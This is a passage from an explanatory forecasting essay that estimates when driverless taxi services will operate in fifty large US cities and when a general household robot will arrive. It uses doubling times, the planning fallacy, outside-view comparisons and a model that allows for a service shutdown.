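The doubling time is harder to estimate. Waymo went from ten areas to 15 in less than seven months, a doubling time of about 11 months. But it has opened no new area since mid-September, and measuring to early December gives a doubling time of 16 months. Over that longer period, the number of big cities where the service is open to everyone rose from about ten to 19, a doubling time of about ten months.

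Those nine extra cities could also be the start of steady growth of about one a month. At that pace, the other 31 would take until August 2029, the same date that doubling every 23 months would give. Ten months of data can't show whether growth is exponential or steady. Company plans don't help much either. According to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026), Waymo expected approval in ten more cities by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, five more areas have opened. An 18-month doubling time is a reasonable middle estimate before taking the outside view.

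Listing the cities is a useful check on the curve. Another 17 of the hundred, including Oakland, Long Beach, Plano and St. Petersburg, are in or next to metropolitan areas that already have a driverless service. Waymo has announced plans for 15 more, including Chicago, Seattle and Philadelphia. Together with the present 22, that makes 54. The companies could therefore meet the milestone by operating in about 26 metropolitan areas, if they expand into the neighbouring cities.

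Companies may have better reasons to expand elsewhere, though. Lambert reports that in October Waymo extended its Los Angeles service to Torrance and its San Diego service to La Jolla, but this added none of the hundred biggest cities to the count.

### Reliability and deployment

Regulators in several states already accept the cars' current reliability. But as the fleet grows, the number of accidents will rise even if the rate per mile stays the same. At Waymo's rate so far, a fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving as much as its cars do now, would be involved in about ten fatal crashes a year. Other drivers might cause most of them, but any one could lead to a suspension. To keep the number of fatal crashes constant, Waymo would have to halve the rate per mile each time its mileage doubled.

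Waymo's funding is a risk because so much of it comes from Alphabet, which reportedly supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February. If Alphabet became unwilling to cover the losses, Waymo might stop expanding to new cities well before it ran out of cars.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

So far the forecast has relied on details about driverless taxis. The outside view starts instead from how long similar projects took. It is meant to correct the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the fallacy in 1979.

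Kahneman had seen this happen in the 1970s, in a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members' private estimates of the time they still needed ranged from 18 to 30 months, but the course took eight years. After collecting these estimates, Kahneman asked the team's expert on school courses how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he hadn't thought to use what he knew about other teams.

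Better evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27 |
| Realistic prediction | 34 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 49 |
| Actual time | 56 |

Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. In another experiment, remembering past projects did little to improve people's predictions, but the bias largely disappeared when they also had to explain how those experiences might apply to the present task. Observers predicting how long someone else would take tended to overestimate the time. A company's own dates therefore need a larger correction than an outsider's.

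The fallacy arises partly because plans leave out unexpected events. Brooks gives an example from space tourism. In January 2026 the rocket company Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to focus on landing people on the Moon, after NASA reopened a contract. A forecast based on the company's rockets and launch sites would not have included this pause. Brooks thinks outside events usually delay new technology, though a war can speed it up.

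People can reasonably disagree about which projects are similar. Uber went from one city in 2010 to a hundred in 2014, counting cities abroad, which would suggest that fifty cities could come very soon, but Uber's drivers brought their own cars. Waymo took more than five years to get from its first area to its tenth, but it spent much of that time making the cars work, so a forecast based on its early pace may be too pessimistic. Earlier forecasts of driverless taxis are another possible comparison. Christiano's first forecast for ten cities was about three years too early, and his second was nearly right.

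Forecasters can justify almost any date if they choose a comparison after seeing the date it implies. It is safer to choose several comparisons in advance and widen the range if they disagree. Uber's expansion and Waymo's early years support opposite adjustments to the doubling time, and Christiano's two forecasts suggest a modest delay. The middle estimate therefore rises from 18 to 21 months, with an 80% range of 12 to 38 months.

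### Adding the chance of an interruption

Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Tesla have together run public driverless services in the United States for about ten company-years. One of them, Cruise, stopped for good after an accident. That suggests each company has about a 10% chance per year of such a shutdown, though with only one case the true figure could be below 1% or above 50%.

Waymo supplies most of the cities, so a long stoppage there would delay the milestone most. At a 21-month doubling time, the 1.4 doublings still needed take about 29 months. The chance of a stoppage in that time is 1 − 0.9^2.4, or roughly 23%. Suppose it would delay the milestone by two years while Waymo recovered or other companies took its place. If *G*(*t*) is the chance of reaching fifty within *t* months without a stoppage, the overall chance is:

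0.77 × *G*(*t*) + 0.23 × *G*(*t* − 24)

Assuming that the logarithm of the doubling time follows a normal distribution, this gives the following dates.

| Chance that the milestone has been met | Date |
|---|---|
| 10% | May 2028 |
| 50% | October 2029 |
| 90% | February 2032 |

The milestone has only about a 3% chance of being reached before 2028, so Brooks's prediction looks safe even though this definition counts more cities than the usual one.

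The formula treats a stoppage and slow growth as independent, but they probably aren't. A serious accident would make regulators elsewhere more cautious and might discourage Alphabet from investing, so growth could stay slow after the service resumed. The 90% date is therefore probably too early.

The next table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each matters.

| Change | New 50% date |
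|---|---|
| Doubling time centred on 12 months | August 2028 |
| Doubling time centred on 30 months | December 2030 |
| No chance of a long stoppage | May 2029 |
| Twice the chance of a long stoppage | June 2030 |
| Waiting lists count | May 2029 |
| Fifty metropolitan areas needed instead of fifty cities | November 2030 |

The doubling time affects the forecast most. Varying it across its plausible range moves the 50% date by more than two years, so it deserves more research than the exact chance of an accident. The definition of the milestone also matters, since requiring fifty metropolitan areas adds about a year.

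The number of qualifying cities at the end of 2027 would be especially informative. The central forecast implies about 29. A count of 40 would mean a doubling time close to 12 months, and a count of 24 would mean more than three years. Tesla could also change the forecast before then. The number of robotaxis it had registered in Texas rose from about 420 in early September 2026 to 1,958 on 4 December. Registration doesn't show that a car is carrying passengers, but if Tesla soon opens in several cities that Waymo doesn't serve, the forecast dates should move earlier.

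### A general household robot

The same steps give a much wider range for a general household robot. To meet this milestone, a robot on sale to American households for less than $30,000 must tidy rooms, do laundry and load a dishwasher in 20 homes it has never seen. It must complete 99% of its chores over a month, with no remote operator. The price and the list of chores are arbitrary, and small changes to either could move the date by years.

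Prototypes exist, but it's less clear what work remains. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have staff operate it remotely for chores it couldn't do alone. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, thinks humanoid demonstrations take place in "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways. He predicted in 2018 that a robot that could just get around almost any American home would not be on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035. He now thinks both dates may be too early, because he has seen no laboratory demonstration of such a robot. He may be too strict about what counts as a demonstration, but nobody can yet show that the remaining work is all engineering.

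Outsiders could follow progress in self-driving cars through the distance between interventions, though the measure was flawed. Household robots have no agreed equivalent. A company can report the share of chores its robot completes, but it chooses the homes and the chores. It is also uncertain how reliable the robot needs to be. A robot that does 20 chores a day and fails at 1% of them will fail about once every five days. That rate may be acceptable if the failure is a dropped sock, but not if it is a pan left on a hot stove.

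Suppose reliability has to improve by a factor of 10 to 10,000, which is 3.3 to 13.3 doublings, and each doubling takes 6 to 24 months. The middle values, 6.6 doublings of 12 months each, give a wait of 6.6 years. If both ranges are 80% ranges and the two quantities are independent, the 80% range for the wait is 2.5 to 18 years. Adding two years for safety tests and production puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 10% by mid-2031, 50% by mid-2035 and 90% by 2046. That range covers about 15 years, compared with less than four for the fifty cities.

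The two quantities are probably correlated, because if household work is harder than it looks, robots will need more improvement and each improvement will take longer. If they are perfectly correlated, the range becomes 2030 to 2055. The range should extend later if robots need an idea that nobody has had yet. The date could also be earlier if AI systems good at research can design better robots or training methods. The outside view doesn't narrow the range much. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002 without leading to a general household robot, but in mathematics, AI solved famous problems decades earlier than researchers expected.
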